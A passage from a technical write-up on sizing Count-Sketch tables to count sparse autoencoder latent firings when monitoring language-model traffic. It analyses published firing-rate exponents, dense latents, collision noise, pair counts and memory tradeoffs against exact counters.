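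*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found much flatter curves in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. Fits over ranks 100 to 10,000 gave exponents of 0.74 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one of about 32,000. These dictionaries differ from those in *Progressive Coding* in both activation function and training, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

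The gap matters because the required table grows quickly as the exponent approaches 1/2. For the top 100 of 2²⁰ features, the squared tail norm divided by the squared count of the hundredth feature is about 71 at an exponent of 1.2, 100 at 1, 206 at 0.74 and 520 at 0.57. A table sized for an exponent of 1.2 would need about seven times as many buckets to keep the same relative accuracy at 0.57.

### Images, web passages and artificial data

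The steepest published curves come from image search. Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, trained an SAE with 18,432 latents on SigLIP2, a model that divides each image into 729 patches, and let 16 latents fire per patch. For each image, they summed each latent's strength over the patches and kept the 16 latents with the largest totals. They then counted the images in which each latent remained. Across seven collections, including birds, cars, textures and food, the curves' exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32. In each collection, at most 1.83% of the latents in use appeared in more than half of the images.

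These exponents are not comparable with those for tokens. An image has about 3,100 active latents before the filter and 16 after it. The filter removes weak and occasional latents, which probably makes the curve steeper. The choice of images may also contribute, because Han and colleagues trained the SAE on a broad set of pictures and applied it to narrow collections, where only 527 to 3,240 latents remained in use. The curve might be similarly steep when monitoring a chatbot that handles a single subject, even if the same dictionary has flatter rates on general text.

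The number of active latents also affects the skew. On the bird images, Han and colleagues found that the first search result was correct 51% of the time with 16 active latents per patch, but 4% of the time with 128. Their explanation is that with 128, most latents appear in nearly every image, so rare latents no longer distinguish one image from another.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries for text-search models, with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token. They measured how often each latent occurred in MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law. A group of latents occurred almost everywhere, and frequency then fell less steeply with rank than it does for words. Removing the most frequent 1% of latents lowered search quality by 1%, while removing the most frequent 10% lowered it by about 8%. The few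 hundred most common latents therefore help little in telling passages apart, but the next few thousand are useful.

| Source | Latents | Counted over | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progressive Coding* | 16,384 to 65,536 | Tokens | 1.00–1.20 |
| Michaud and colleagues | About 16,000 and 32,000 | Tokens | 0.74 and 0.57 |
| Han and colleagues | 18,432 | Images, after filtering | 1.20–2.32 |
| Clavié and colleagues | 32,768 | Web passages | None given |

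The exponent of 0.5 in *SynthSAEBench* does not belong in this table, because the researchers chose it to generate artificial data. They set the firing rates of 16,384 features between 0.4 and 0.0005. A pure power law with that exponent would only fall from 0.4 to about 0.003, so the benchmark's curve must fall faster somewhere. Its rarest features still fire about once in 2,000 inputs, a thousand times as often as the rarest feature in the running example.

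The benchmark's true firings are known. SAEs with more active latents detected more of them but also produced more false ones. A measured firing rate therefore depends on the SAE's settings as well as the network, so two dictionaries for the same layer can give different curves.

### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

A dense latent is one that fires on more than a tenth of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines them mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 latents. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 21 dense latents respond to the first letter of the next token. These are 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 105 in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Dense latents are more common in the last two layers than in the middle ones. The running example has only four, so it understates the number of very common features.

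Many developers suspected that dense latents were a by-product of training. To test this, the researchers trained a TopK dictionary on the last layer and identified the directions its dense latents occupied. They then removed those directions from the activations and trained a new dictionary, which had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones returned. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

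Most of the densest latents come in opposite pairs. The researchers gave each latent *i* the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

where **e**ᵢ is the latent's encoder probe and **v**ᵢ its decoder direction. If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Each such pair represents the two sides of a single line, because a latent's strength cannot be negative. Subtracting one latent's summed strength from the other's gives the average position on that line, but it hides how often each side was active.

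The researchers found a function for some of the dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or affect how certain the model is about the next token. A change in how often these latents fire could therefore reflect longer paragraphs or a different writing style, with no change in subject.

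Another group, in the middle layers, appears to track the subject of the current text. One latent fired on facts about casinos in one text and on healthcare in another. To test this, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one side of an opposite pair while it wrote a continuation, and a second language model judged which side the continuation resembled. The second model called 2–5% of cases unclear when it used examples from the same text, and 53–80% when it used examples from other texts. Adding up such a latent's firings over a week of traffic would mix many unrelated subjects.

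The categories cover less than half of the dense latents. The researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Dense latents also occur together so often that an SAE can reconstruct the activations from combinations of the true features instead of the individual features.

### Which features get a latent

Firing rates influence the dictionary before any monitor uses it. Michaud and colleagues treat the training of an SAE as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If feature *i* occurs on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens and has *n*ᵢ of the *N* latents, the average loss is

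$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) is the loss on a token that contains the feature. For a feature that is simply on or off, suppose the loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one. A first latent then saves *p*ᵢ(1 − λ) on average and a second saves nothing, so the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the *N* most frequent features.

Templeton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency in the training data exceeded a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that ever fired. The threshold was about one in a million for their smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for their largest. A rarer concept will usually have no position in the count vector. Because the threshold applies to frequency in the training data,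 a concept that was rare there can lack a latent even if it is common in the traffic an operator monitors.

Features that occupy several dimensions, which Michaud and colleagues call feature manifolds, could leave even fewer latents for rare concepts. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each responsible for a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues assume that *p*ᵢ is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*ᵢ^−β. At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount on every feature that has any, which gives

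$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is greater than α, the number of features with a latent grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, the most common features take up most of the latents, and that number grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation, a single manifold among otherwise simple features took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. A monitor's count of such a feature would be spread over many latents, none of which represents the whole feature.

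The extreme case may not occur in practice. When Michaud and colleagues also varied the strength of an artificial manifold, which they consider more realistic, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They leave open whether real dictionaries are affected. They also state that the Gemma Scope curves would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own formula, however, exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 give α values of −0.43 and −0.26, which would make the harmful case less likely. The exponents in *Progressive Coding* give an α between 0 and 0.2. All these values assume that latents fire as often as the underlying features, but absorption and splitting can prevent this.

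Some latents never fire. A latent that doesn't fire in a sample may just be rare, because one that fires on average three times in 10⁷ tokens has a 5% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. Some latents that never fire seem to be left over from training. In one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues found a small group that each pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. In every case, the other latent did not fire in more than 250 million tokens.

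Dead latents add no noise to a sketch, but looking one up still returns the noise in its buckets. An operator could leave dead latents out of the search for frequent features, but a long-silent latent that starts to fire may signal a new kind of traffic. A sketch would not show that first firing, though an exact counter would.

### Error is small compared with each count

The Count-Sketch theorems assume very little about the data. Most of the assumptions that real firing rates break come from how people interpret the theorems or from the rough estimates they use alongside them.

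The assumption that a feature's count exceeds the error scale γ is false for nearly every feature in the running example. With 4,096 buckets per row, γ is about 34,500 firings, and only the top 1,450 features, or 0.14% of the dictionary, fire more often than that. The Count-Sketch error bound still holds for the other features, but the error it allows can be as large as their counts, so it does not ensure useful estimates.

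A steeper tail does not help. If every feature below rank 50,000 stopped firing, γ would fall by only about half a percent, because the features just outside the top 512 would still produce nearly all the noise. More of the dictionary would also have counts far below γ. If the true exponent is closer to 0.57, the rarest features contribute more of the noise, so a drop in the tail would lower γ more.

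### No single feature dominates

Dense latents can cause large errors in a table with one row. Suppose 100 latents each fire on a fifth of 10⁸ tokens, or 20 million times. In a row of 4,096 buckets, about 2.4% of features share a bucket with at least one of them. For a dictionary of 2²⁰ features, about 25,000 estimates would be off by around 20 million.

Taking the median over several rows makes such errors much rarer. With five rows, about 36 features would still have errors of that size, and with nine rows the expected number is 0.06. This works because there are far more buckets than dense latents. With only 128 buckets per row, a five-row table would give such errors for roughly a fifth of the dictionary. If the rows are long enough, the error bound in the 2002 theorem excludes the dense latents. Keeping exact counters for the dense latents would avoid the collisions altogether.

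One-row hashing also assumes that the largest entry is small compared with the vector's length. In the running example, the top count is 78% of the length, far too large for the feature-hashing theorem to apply to a table of practical size. The 100 equally dense latents would each have a count of at most 10% of the length. So a few latents with much higher counts than the rest are worse for measuring length than a large group with similar counts.

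Pairs of features are harder to sketch than single features. A hundred dense latents form 4,950 pairs, and if each latent fires independently on a fifth of tokens, each pair occurs about 4 million times in 10⁸ tokens. A row of 4,096 buckets would then average more than one of these frequent pairs per bucket. An operator could avoid this by leaving dense latents out of the pairs.

### Collision noise follows a bell curve

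In the running example, a row's error is far from Gaussian. Its standard deviation is about one million, so a Gaussian would put half of all errors above 675,000, but a direct calculation puts half of them above only about 19,000. Errors of more than 10 million are also far more common than a Gaussian would predict, because about one row in 800 has a collision with one of the top five features.

When *z* = 1, the number of features with a count above *x* falls as 1/*x*, so the chance of colliding with one falls at the same rate. The resulting error closely follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a narrow centre and very long tails. For other values of *z*, the chance of colliding with a feature whose count is above *x* falls as *x*^(−1/*z*). The variance then converges as the range of counts grows only if *z* is below 1/2, the same threshold as for the tail norm.

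With five rows, half of the median estimates in the running example would be within about 9,000 firings of the true count. The distribution of the median approaches a bell curve as the number of rows grows, which explains the shape Minton and Price saw in their simulations, but it is a mistake to use a bell curve to set error margins for a table with few rows. Neither their theorem nor the 2002 proof assumes Gaussian noise.

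An operator can measure the noise by looking up several thousand ID numbers that belong to no latent. The true value for each is zero, so the spread of the estimates shows how large the errors are. If dense latents have exact counters, the program has to leave them out of the sketch's table for this test to reflect the actual noise.

### Summed strengths are stable

The usual bound still holds for a monitor that sums strengths, with summed strengths in place of counts. It doesn't cover how much a feature's true total varies between two similar weeks, which depends on how unequal the strengths are. If a feature fires 10,000 times on average, independently and always with strength 1, its total varies by about 1%. If 1% of its firings have strength 100 instead, the variation rises to about 5%, and a few extra strong firings can look like a trend.

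Little published evidence shows how unequal firing strengths are within one latent. *Progressive Coding* reports exponents of 1.03 to 1.27 for mean squared strength, but these describe differences between latents. A latent that fires often will have a high mean square even if all its firings are equally strong. *SynthSAEBench* draws its artificial strengths from a bell curve cut off at zero, so it has no very strong firings to reveal the problem.

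Strengths still contain useful information. *Progressive Coding* reports that when only part of a dictionary was kept, choosing latents by mean squared strength gave better reconstructions than choosing them by firing rate. A monitor could limit the effect of extreme values by capping each strength or taking its square root. Clavié and colleagues take the square root of a latent's total for each document, because a summed strength behaves differently from a word count. Any such transformation has to come before the values are added to the sketch, because each bucket mixes the totals of many features.

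### Firing rates are steady

Firing rates change with the text. *Dense SAE Latents* describes latents in the middle layers that stay active over long stretches of consecutive tokens, and a latent for a particular subject will fire mostly in documents about it. If a feature fires in bursts of *B* tokens, its count varies about √*B* times as much as it would if the firings were independent. For a feature that fires 50,000 times in bursts of 50, the count typically varies by about 1,600 between samples instead of 220.

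The error bound holds for any stream, including one with bursts, but the tail norm differs from period to period. Suppose a customer sends an extra 10 million tokens on one subject, and 1,000 otherwise rare features each fire on 1% of them, gaining 100,000 firings each. In the running example, γ rises from about 34,500 to 60,000, so an error margin from the previous week would be too small. A burst in a single feature has much less effect, because that feature joins the *k* most frequent items, which the tail norm excludes.

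During a burst, the estimated counts become less accurate even for features that did not change. Subtracting the previous week's table does not remove this extra noise, because the burst remains in the difference. The operator therefore has to measure the noise again for each period.

### Few features are active per token

This assumption concerns the decoding of activations, not the sketch. If the 100 dense latents each fire on a fifth of tokens, an average of 20 would be active per token. In an SAE with 50 active latents per token, that would leave an average of 30 for the other latents. With TopK, a text that activates more dense latents than usual leaves even fewer.

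The recovery theorems still hold if *k* includes the dense features. But the width that linear probes need grows roughly with *k*², so 50 active features require almost three times the width that 30 do. A designer who counts only the rare, interpretable features would greatly underestimate the interference.

The retraining experiment on dense latents suggests a possible remedy, which is to remove their directions first and decode the rest separately. For a hundred latents, this would remove at most 100 dimensions, and fewer if some of the latents form opposite pairs. But it would also remove any part of a rare feature that lies in those directions, and nobody has tested whether it makes the counts of rare features more accurate.

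Count-Sketch can recover the counts exactly only if most features never fire during the period. In the running example even the rarest feature fires about 48 times, so having few active features per token does not help with exact recovery.

### Features fire independently

Count-Sketch does not need features to fire independently, because its table depends only on the total counts. Independence does matter for the estimates of false firings in a layer with random feature directions, where 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions gave about 3 false firings per token.

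Features that tend to occur together make the number of active features vary more from token to token. Suppose half of all tokens have 25 active features and half have 75, so the average is still 50. The tokens with 25 produce almost no false firings, but those with 75 produce about 110 each for a dictionary of a million features. The average number of false firings per token rises from 3 to about 55, although no individual feature fires more often.

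Correlation also affects which latents the dictionary contains. When correlations between features in *SynthSAEBench* were stronger, SAEs explained more of the variance but were slightly worse at detecting individual features. The paper relates this to earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features into a single latent. A merged latent's count can rise because either feature has become more common, and the count vector doesn't show which.

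## How many features a sketch of a given size can track

From the measured firing rates and the Count-Sketch error bound, we can calculate the capacity of a table of a given size, meaning the number of features whose counts it can track. Nobody has published measurements of such a table, so the figures for the running example are calculated from the error bounds and the assumed firing rates.

### From the error scale to a rank

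Suppose the feature of rank *i* fires *c*/*i*ᶻ times, with *z* above 1/2. A table can track a feature with tolerance ε if the error scale γ is at most ε times the feature's count. At ε = 1 the error scale can be as large as the count, and at ε = 0.1 it can be at most a tenth of the count.

Charikar and colleagues require at least 8*k* buckets per row, so with *b* buckets the bound can leave out the *k* = *b*/8 most frequent features. If the dictionary is much larger than *k*, the sum of squared Zipf counts gives

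$$\gamma^2 \;\approx\; \frac{c^2}{b}\cdot\frac{(b/8)^{1-2z}}{2z-1} \;=\; \frac{c^2\,8^{2z-1}}{(2z-1)\,b^{2z}}$$

Setting *c*/*i*ᶻ equal to γ/ε and solving for *i* gives the last rank that the table can follow:

$$i^{*} \;=\; b\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{2z-1}}{8^{\,z-1/2}}\right)^{1/z}$$

The expression in brackets depends only on ε and *z*, so the number of features the sketch can track grows in proportion to the number of buckets per row. The constant *c* cancels out, so processing a longer stream doesn't help, because the noise grows as fast as the counts.

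At *z* = 1 the formula reduces to *i*\* = ε*b*/√8. A table with five rows then uses about 14 counters for each feature it can track at ε = 1, and about 141 at ε = 0.1. Exact counting uses only one counter per feature, but the operator has to choose the features in advance, which the sketch doesn't require. A five-row table that is smaller than an array of exact counters for the whole dictionary can track at most 7% of the features at ε = 1 and 0.7% at ε = 0.1.

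### A table of 1.3 megabytes

In the running example of 2²⁰ features and 10⁸ tokens, a table with five rows of 65,536 buckets takes 1.3 megabytes at four bytes per bucket, compared with 4.2 megabytes for exact counters.

The error scale γ is about 2,160 firings. Only about the 23,000 most frequent features, 2% of the dictionary, have counts above γ, and only the top 2,300 have counts above ten times γ. A feature that fires once in a million tokens has a count of 100, less than a twentieth of γ. Reducing γ to a third of that count would require about 3.3 million buckets per row, three times the number of features in the dictionary.

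However, γ differs from both the proven limit on the error and the typical error. The proven limit is 8γ, and Minton and Price found that the typical error after taking the median is much smaller than the worst case. With five rows, half of all estimates in the running example fall within about 570 firings of the true count.

| Measure of error | Firings | Rank where the count equals it | Rank where the count is ten times it |
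|---|---|---|---|
| Proven limit, 8γ | 17,300 | 2,900 | 290 |
| Error scale, γ | 2,160 | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Typical error, five rows | 570 | 88,000 | 8,800 |

The last row suits an operator who looks up a few named features and can tolerate an occasional bad estimate. It is much too optimistic for searching the whole dictionary, because even unlikely errors will affect some of a million features. The next table compares the number of features that fired more often than a threshold with the number of rare features whose estimates exceed it only because of collisions.

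| Threshold | Features truly above it | Rare features above it by error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,160 (γ) | 23,000 | 34,000 |
| 10,800 (5γ) | 4,600 | 430 |
| 21,600 (10γ) | 2,300 | 56 |

At a threshold of γ, false entries would outnumber real ones. Nine rows of the same length would cut the number of false entries at the highest threshold from 56 to about 0.2, but the table would grow to 2.4 megabytes.

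### Flatter and steeper firing curves

Published exponents for firing rates on tokens range from 0.57 to 1.20. The next table shows how many features the same sketch, with 65,536 buckets per row, can track over that range and at the exponent of 0.5 from *SynthSAEBench*, for a dictionary of 2²⁰ features. The calculation ends the tail at the last feature instead of extending it to infinity, which matters for the flatter curves.

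| Exponent | Rank where the count equals γ | Rank where the count is ten times γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13,500 | 135 |
| 0.57 | 16,800 | 300 |
| 0.74 | 21,800 | 970 |
| 1 | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| 1.2 | 22,400 | 3,300 |

The middle column hardly changes over the measured range, but the last changes by a factor of eleven. A count ten times as large occurs at a rank smaller by a factor of 10^(1/*z*), which is 10 at *z* = 1 and 57 at *z* = 0.57. A designer who doesn't know the exponent can still predict roughly how many features will rise above the noise, but not how many the table will count accurately.

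### Exact counters for millions of latents

Larger dictionaries do little to strengthen the case for a sketch. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. One four-byte counter per latent would take 64 megabytes, but over that many tokens the counter would overflow for any latent that fires on more than about 11% of them. Eight-byte counters would avoid this and take 128 megabytes.

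Training already requires a record of whether each of the 16 million latents has fired recently. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and they add a term to the training loss to get dead latents firing again. Only 7% of the latents in this SAE were dead, compared with up to 90% in test versions without such measures, so few exact counters would be used on dead latents.

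### The same memory spent in other ways

Suppose a monitor has only 1.3 megabytes of memory. In the next table, each list entry takes eight bytes, four for the feature number and four for the count.

| Method | What fits | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Count-Sketch | 5 rows of 65,536 buckets | Half of all estimates within 570 firings |
| Exact counters for a fixed list | 163,840 features | No error for 16% of the dictionary, no information on the rest |
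| SpaceSaving | 163,840 entries | No error above about 1,320 firings |
| Random sample of tokens | About 92,000 tokens | Error of about 15% for a feature with 50,000 firings |
| Exact list and sketch, half each | 81,920 features and 5 rows of 32,768 buckets | No error on the list, and a jump to 3,000 firings visible elsewhere |

SpaceSaving, which keeps counters only for a changing list of frequent items, has a guaranteed limit well below γ. This limit comes from the bound by Berinde and colleagues and doesn't account for the memory that a fast implementation needs for pointers. If the pointers left room for only half as many entries, the limit would be about 3,200 firings.

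The sample does badly here because it needs an entry for every feature that appears in it, and even 92,000 tokens contain about 164,000 different features. Sampling saves more computation than memory, since the monitor doesn't have to run the SAE on the tokens it skips. For common features, using a full array of 4.2 megabytes with a random 1% of the tokens is a better tradeoff than any method in the table. The error for a feature with 50,000 firings would be about 4.5%, and the monitor would do a hundredth of the encoding work.

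The divided memory in the last row is the most useful arrangement for detecting rare features that become common. It assumes that an operator has counted features on a pilot sample and put the 81,920 most frequent ones on the exact list. The remaining features each fire at most about 610 times, but the noise in one row of the sketch is about 900 firings, so the sketch can't measure any of them at their usual rates. Because none of these features is large, their noise roughly follows a bell curve, and a threshold of 3,000 firings would produce almost no false alarms, whereas in the undivided sketch the estimates for 56 rare features would exceed a threshold seven times as high.

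### Why researchers count pairs

Sketches can save more memory when counting pairs of features, as several recent studies do. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines the side effects of steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to change a model's output. One of its predictors is based on how often each other feature fires when the steered feature fires.

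Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom examined which latents fire on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members fired together more often than expected by chance. One cluster contained latents for "some of" and "all of", which fired together on phrases such as "many of". Clusters were smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries.

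Some of these counts take little memory to keep exactly. To study one feature, an operator needs one counter for each possible partner, or 4.2 megabytes for 2²⁰ features. A hundred features take 420 megabytes. Short streams also contain few pairs. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* used only a handful of prompts, and a thousand tokens with 50 active latents each produce at most 1.2 million different pairs. Memory becomes a problem when the operator wants to count all pairs over a long stream.

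### How many pairs occur

An array with a four-byte counter for each of the 550 billion possible pairs would take 2.2 terabytes, but far fewer pairs occur. If the features in the running example fired independently, 10⁸ tokens would contain about 2.6 billion pair firings, spread over roughly 800 million different pairs. A list of only those pairs, at 12 bytes each, would take about 10 gigabytes.

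A sketch with five rows of 2²⁶ buckets takes 1.3 gigabytes. Its γ is about 7 joint firings, and about 23 million pairs fire together more often than that. The sketch saves seven-eighths of the memory, and the pairs it loses are mostly those that fired together only a few times. This is a favourable case, since real features don't fire independently and most dictionaries have more than 7.2 active latents per token.

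In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of a model layer and another on its output, then studied how the first SAE's latents affect the second's. Each SAE has 32 active latents per token, so each token produces 1,024 pairs of an input latent and an output latent. They report counts of these pairs over 10,000 web documents, with averages that include only pairs that occurred.

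| Model and layer | Median count | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean² ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3 | 179 | 5,850 | 10,700 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 2 | 63 | 2,290 | 2,000 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 6 | 119 | 2,150 | 2,400 |

The last column estimates the standard deviation as the squared mean divided by the median. This is a close approximation for a strongly skewed lognormal distribution, where the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. The estimate is close to the actual standard deviation for the two larger models but off by nearly a factor of two for the smallest. A lognormal curve is therefore a reasonable approximation of the full distribution in Pythia-410M, although the mean, median and standard deviation alone can't confirm its shape.

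The two SAEs for that model have 65,536 latents each, which gives 4.3 billion possible pairs. If a document averages 400 tokens, the counts imply that about 34 million pairs occurred, less than 1% of those possible. An exact list would take about 275 megabytes at eight bytes per pair, while a sketch with five rows of 2²⁰ buckets would take 21 megabytes. Under the lognormal assumption, the sketch's γ is about 1,550, and about 400,000 pairs, or 1.1% of those that occurred, have counts above it. About 22,000 have counts above ten times γ. The median pair has six joint firings, which is too far below the noise to track.

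SpaceSaving again does well on a single stream. It could hold 2.6 million pairs in 21 megabytes, and the same bound limits its error to about 740. Farnik and colleagues didn't need either method because they kept exact statistics for every pair that occurred.

An exact list grows as more text arrives. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted how often latents in adjacent layers fired together, covering about 6 billion pairs of latents across 11 pairs of layers. For layers 4 and 5, at most 4% of the latent pairs had fired together more than ten times after 2 million tokens, compared with 14% after 10 million. A sketch stays the same size however much text it processes, though its noise grows with the counts.

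### A trillion-scale test of Count-Sketch on pairs

The closest published test of Count-Sketch on pairs comes from statistics. In *Active Sampling Count Sketch (ASCS) for Online Sparse Estimation*, Dai, Desai and colleagues (2020) looked for strongly correlated pairs of variables in data sets too large for an exact table. One data set of DNA fragments had 144 trillion pairs, which would take half a petabyte to store, while their sketch used 2 gigabytes.

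Plain Count-Sketch did poorly. The thousand pairs it ranked highest had an average correlation of only 0.35. Most pairs of variables were unrelated, but random variation gave each a small apparent correlation, and trillions of these errors added up in the buckets.

Dai and colleagues therefore limited which pairs go into the table. Their program adds every pair during an initial exploration period. After that, it looks up each pair's current estimate before adding the pair, and skips it if the estimate is below a steadily rising threshold. This stops weak pairs from contributing noise while strong pairs continue to accumulate. With the same 2 gigabytes of memory, the average correlation of the top thousand pairs was close to 1. Plain Count-Sketch needed about ten times the memory to do as well.

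The filter can cause a feature monitor to miss changes. Dai and colleagues assume that the data are in random order and suggest shuffling the stream to ensure this. If a pair of features starts to fire together only in the second half of the week, its estimate will be low when the filter begins, so the program will discard its updates. Filtering also means that tables from different machines can no longer be added, because each machine skips different pairs. The method is better suited to surveying stored activations than to detecting change.

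### Pair counts that mean something

The largest pair counts mostly involve common latents, which often fire together by chance. Clarke and colleagues therefore divided the number of tokens on which both latents fired by the number on which at least one did. This calculation requires each latent's own count, which an exact array can store in little memory. Clarke and colleagues also ignored firings on special tokens, such as the start-of-text token, which they found caused much of the joint firing in Gemma 2 2B.

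*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits a statistical model that separates direct links between two latents from the effects of their firing rates and of other latents. A strong negative link means that two latents rarely fire together, for example because each covers a different part of the same concept. Such links between rare features are hard to find with any counting method. In the running example, independent features of ranks 1,000 and 10,000 would fire together only 2.5 times on average in 10⁸ tokens, so a count of zero would be weak evidence that they exclude each other.

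### Separate counts for users, periods and machines

Keeping a separate count vector for every hour of a year requires 8,760 vectors. In the running example, exact arrays would take 37 gigabytes in total, and sketch tables of 1.3 megabytes each would take 11 gigabytes. Both fit on an ordinary disk, so the saving hardly justifies losing 98% of the features.

When a sketch is used to compare two periods, the noise comes from changes in counts, so the rank formula doesn't apply. If tokens are independent and no rate has changed, the difference between a feature's two counts is proportional to the square root of its count. At *z* = 1 these differences follow a Zipf curve with an exponent of 1/2, the exponent at which rare features contribute as much noise as common ones. The noise is then about 150 firings in a row of 65,536 buckets and a little under 600 in a row of 4,096. Doubling the number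 of buckets reduces this noise by a factor of only 1.4, whereas it halves γ for the counts themselves. If features fire in bursts of 50 tokens, the noise in the larger row rises to about 1,000. Either way, a feature that goes from 100 firings to 10,000 remains visible.

Sketches save more memory when counts are kept separately for each user. A user who sends 10,000 tokens would activate about 29,000 different features, and an exact list of them takes about 230 kilobytes, or 230 gigabytes for a million such users. A sketch with five rows of 1,024 buckets takes 20 kilobytes per user, or 20 gigabytes in all. Its γ is about 14 firings, and it can track about 360 features per user at ε = 1 and 36 at ε = 0.1. That might be enough to notice that a user's traffic has an unusual subject, but not to find a feature that fired twice. Adding the tables of many users gives a valid table for the group,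 but it can still track only about 360 features at ε = 1.

Sketches and exact arrays are equally simple to merge across machines. A thousand machines reporting once a minute would send a total of 4.2 gigabytes a minute with exact arrays and 1.3 gigabytes with sketches. In 2009 Cormode and Hadjieleftheriou thought it less clear whether counter-based lists such as SpaceSaving's could be merged without losing accuracy, so easy merging was then an advantage of sketches over those lists.

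Merging counts also requires every machine to use the same rule for deciding when a latent fires. *MetaSAEs* (2026) deals with SAEs that keep the largest strengths over a whole batch of tokens. Whether a latent fires on one token then depends on the other tokens in the batch, so two machines could record different firings for the same text. To remove this dependence, *MetaSAEs* used 5 million tokens to choose a fixed threshold for each latent that kept its firing rate as close as possible to the original. A monitor that uses such an SAE should set thresholds the same way before counting.

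### Choosing a size

These steps lead from the operator's needs to a table size, or to the conclusion that exact counters are better.

1. Multiply the number of items by the number of separate count vectors and by four bytes. If the result fits in memory, use exact counters. If few of the possible items occur, work out the size of an exact list as well.
2. Count items exactly on a pilot sample. For pairs, use a hash function to select one pair in a thousand and count only those, which is enough to estimate how the counts fall with rank.
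3. Give exact counters to dense latents and to any features of special concern, and leave them out of the sketch.
4. Choose the smallest count that matters and the tolerance ε. Then try successive powers of two for *b* until γ, calculated without the *b*/8 largest remaining counts, is at most ε times that count. A latent that misses 14% of its cases gives little reason to set ε far below 0.1.
5. Use about five rows to look up named items and about nine to search the whole dictionary.
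6. Measure the actual noise in every period by looking up unused item numbers.

In the running example, suppose an operator wants to count features with at least 50,000 firings to within 10%, and for simplicity puts all features in the sketch. Then γ must be at most 5,000, which requires about 28,300 buckets per row. If that is rounded up to 32,768, five rows take 0.66 megabytes, about a sixth of the size of the exact array. If the operator instead wants to count features with at least 5,000 firings to within 10%, each row needs about 280,000 buckets. Five such rows take 5.6 megabytes even without rounding up, which is more than the 4.2 megabytes needed for exact counters for the entire dictionary.
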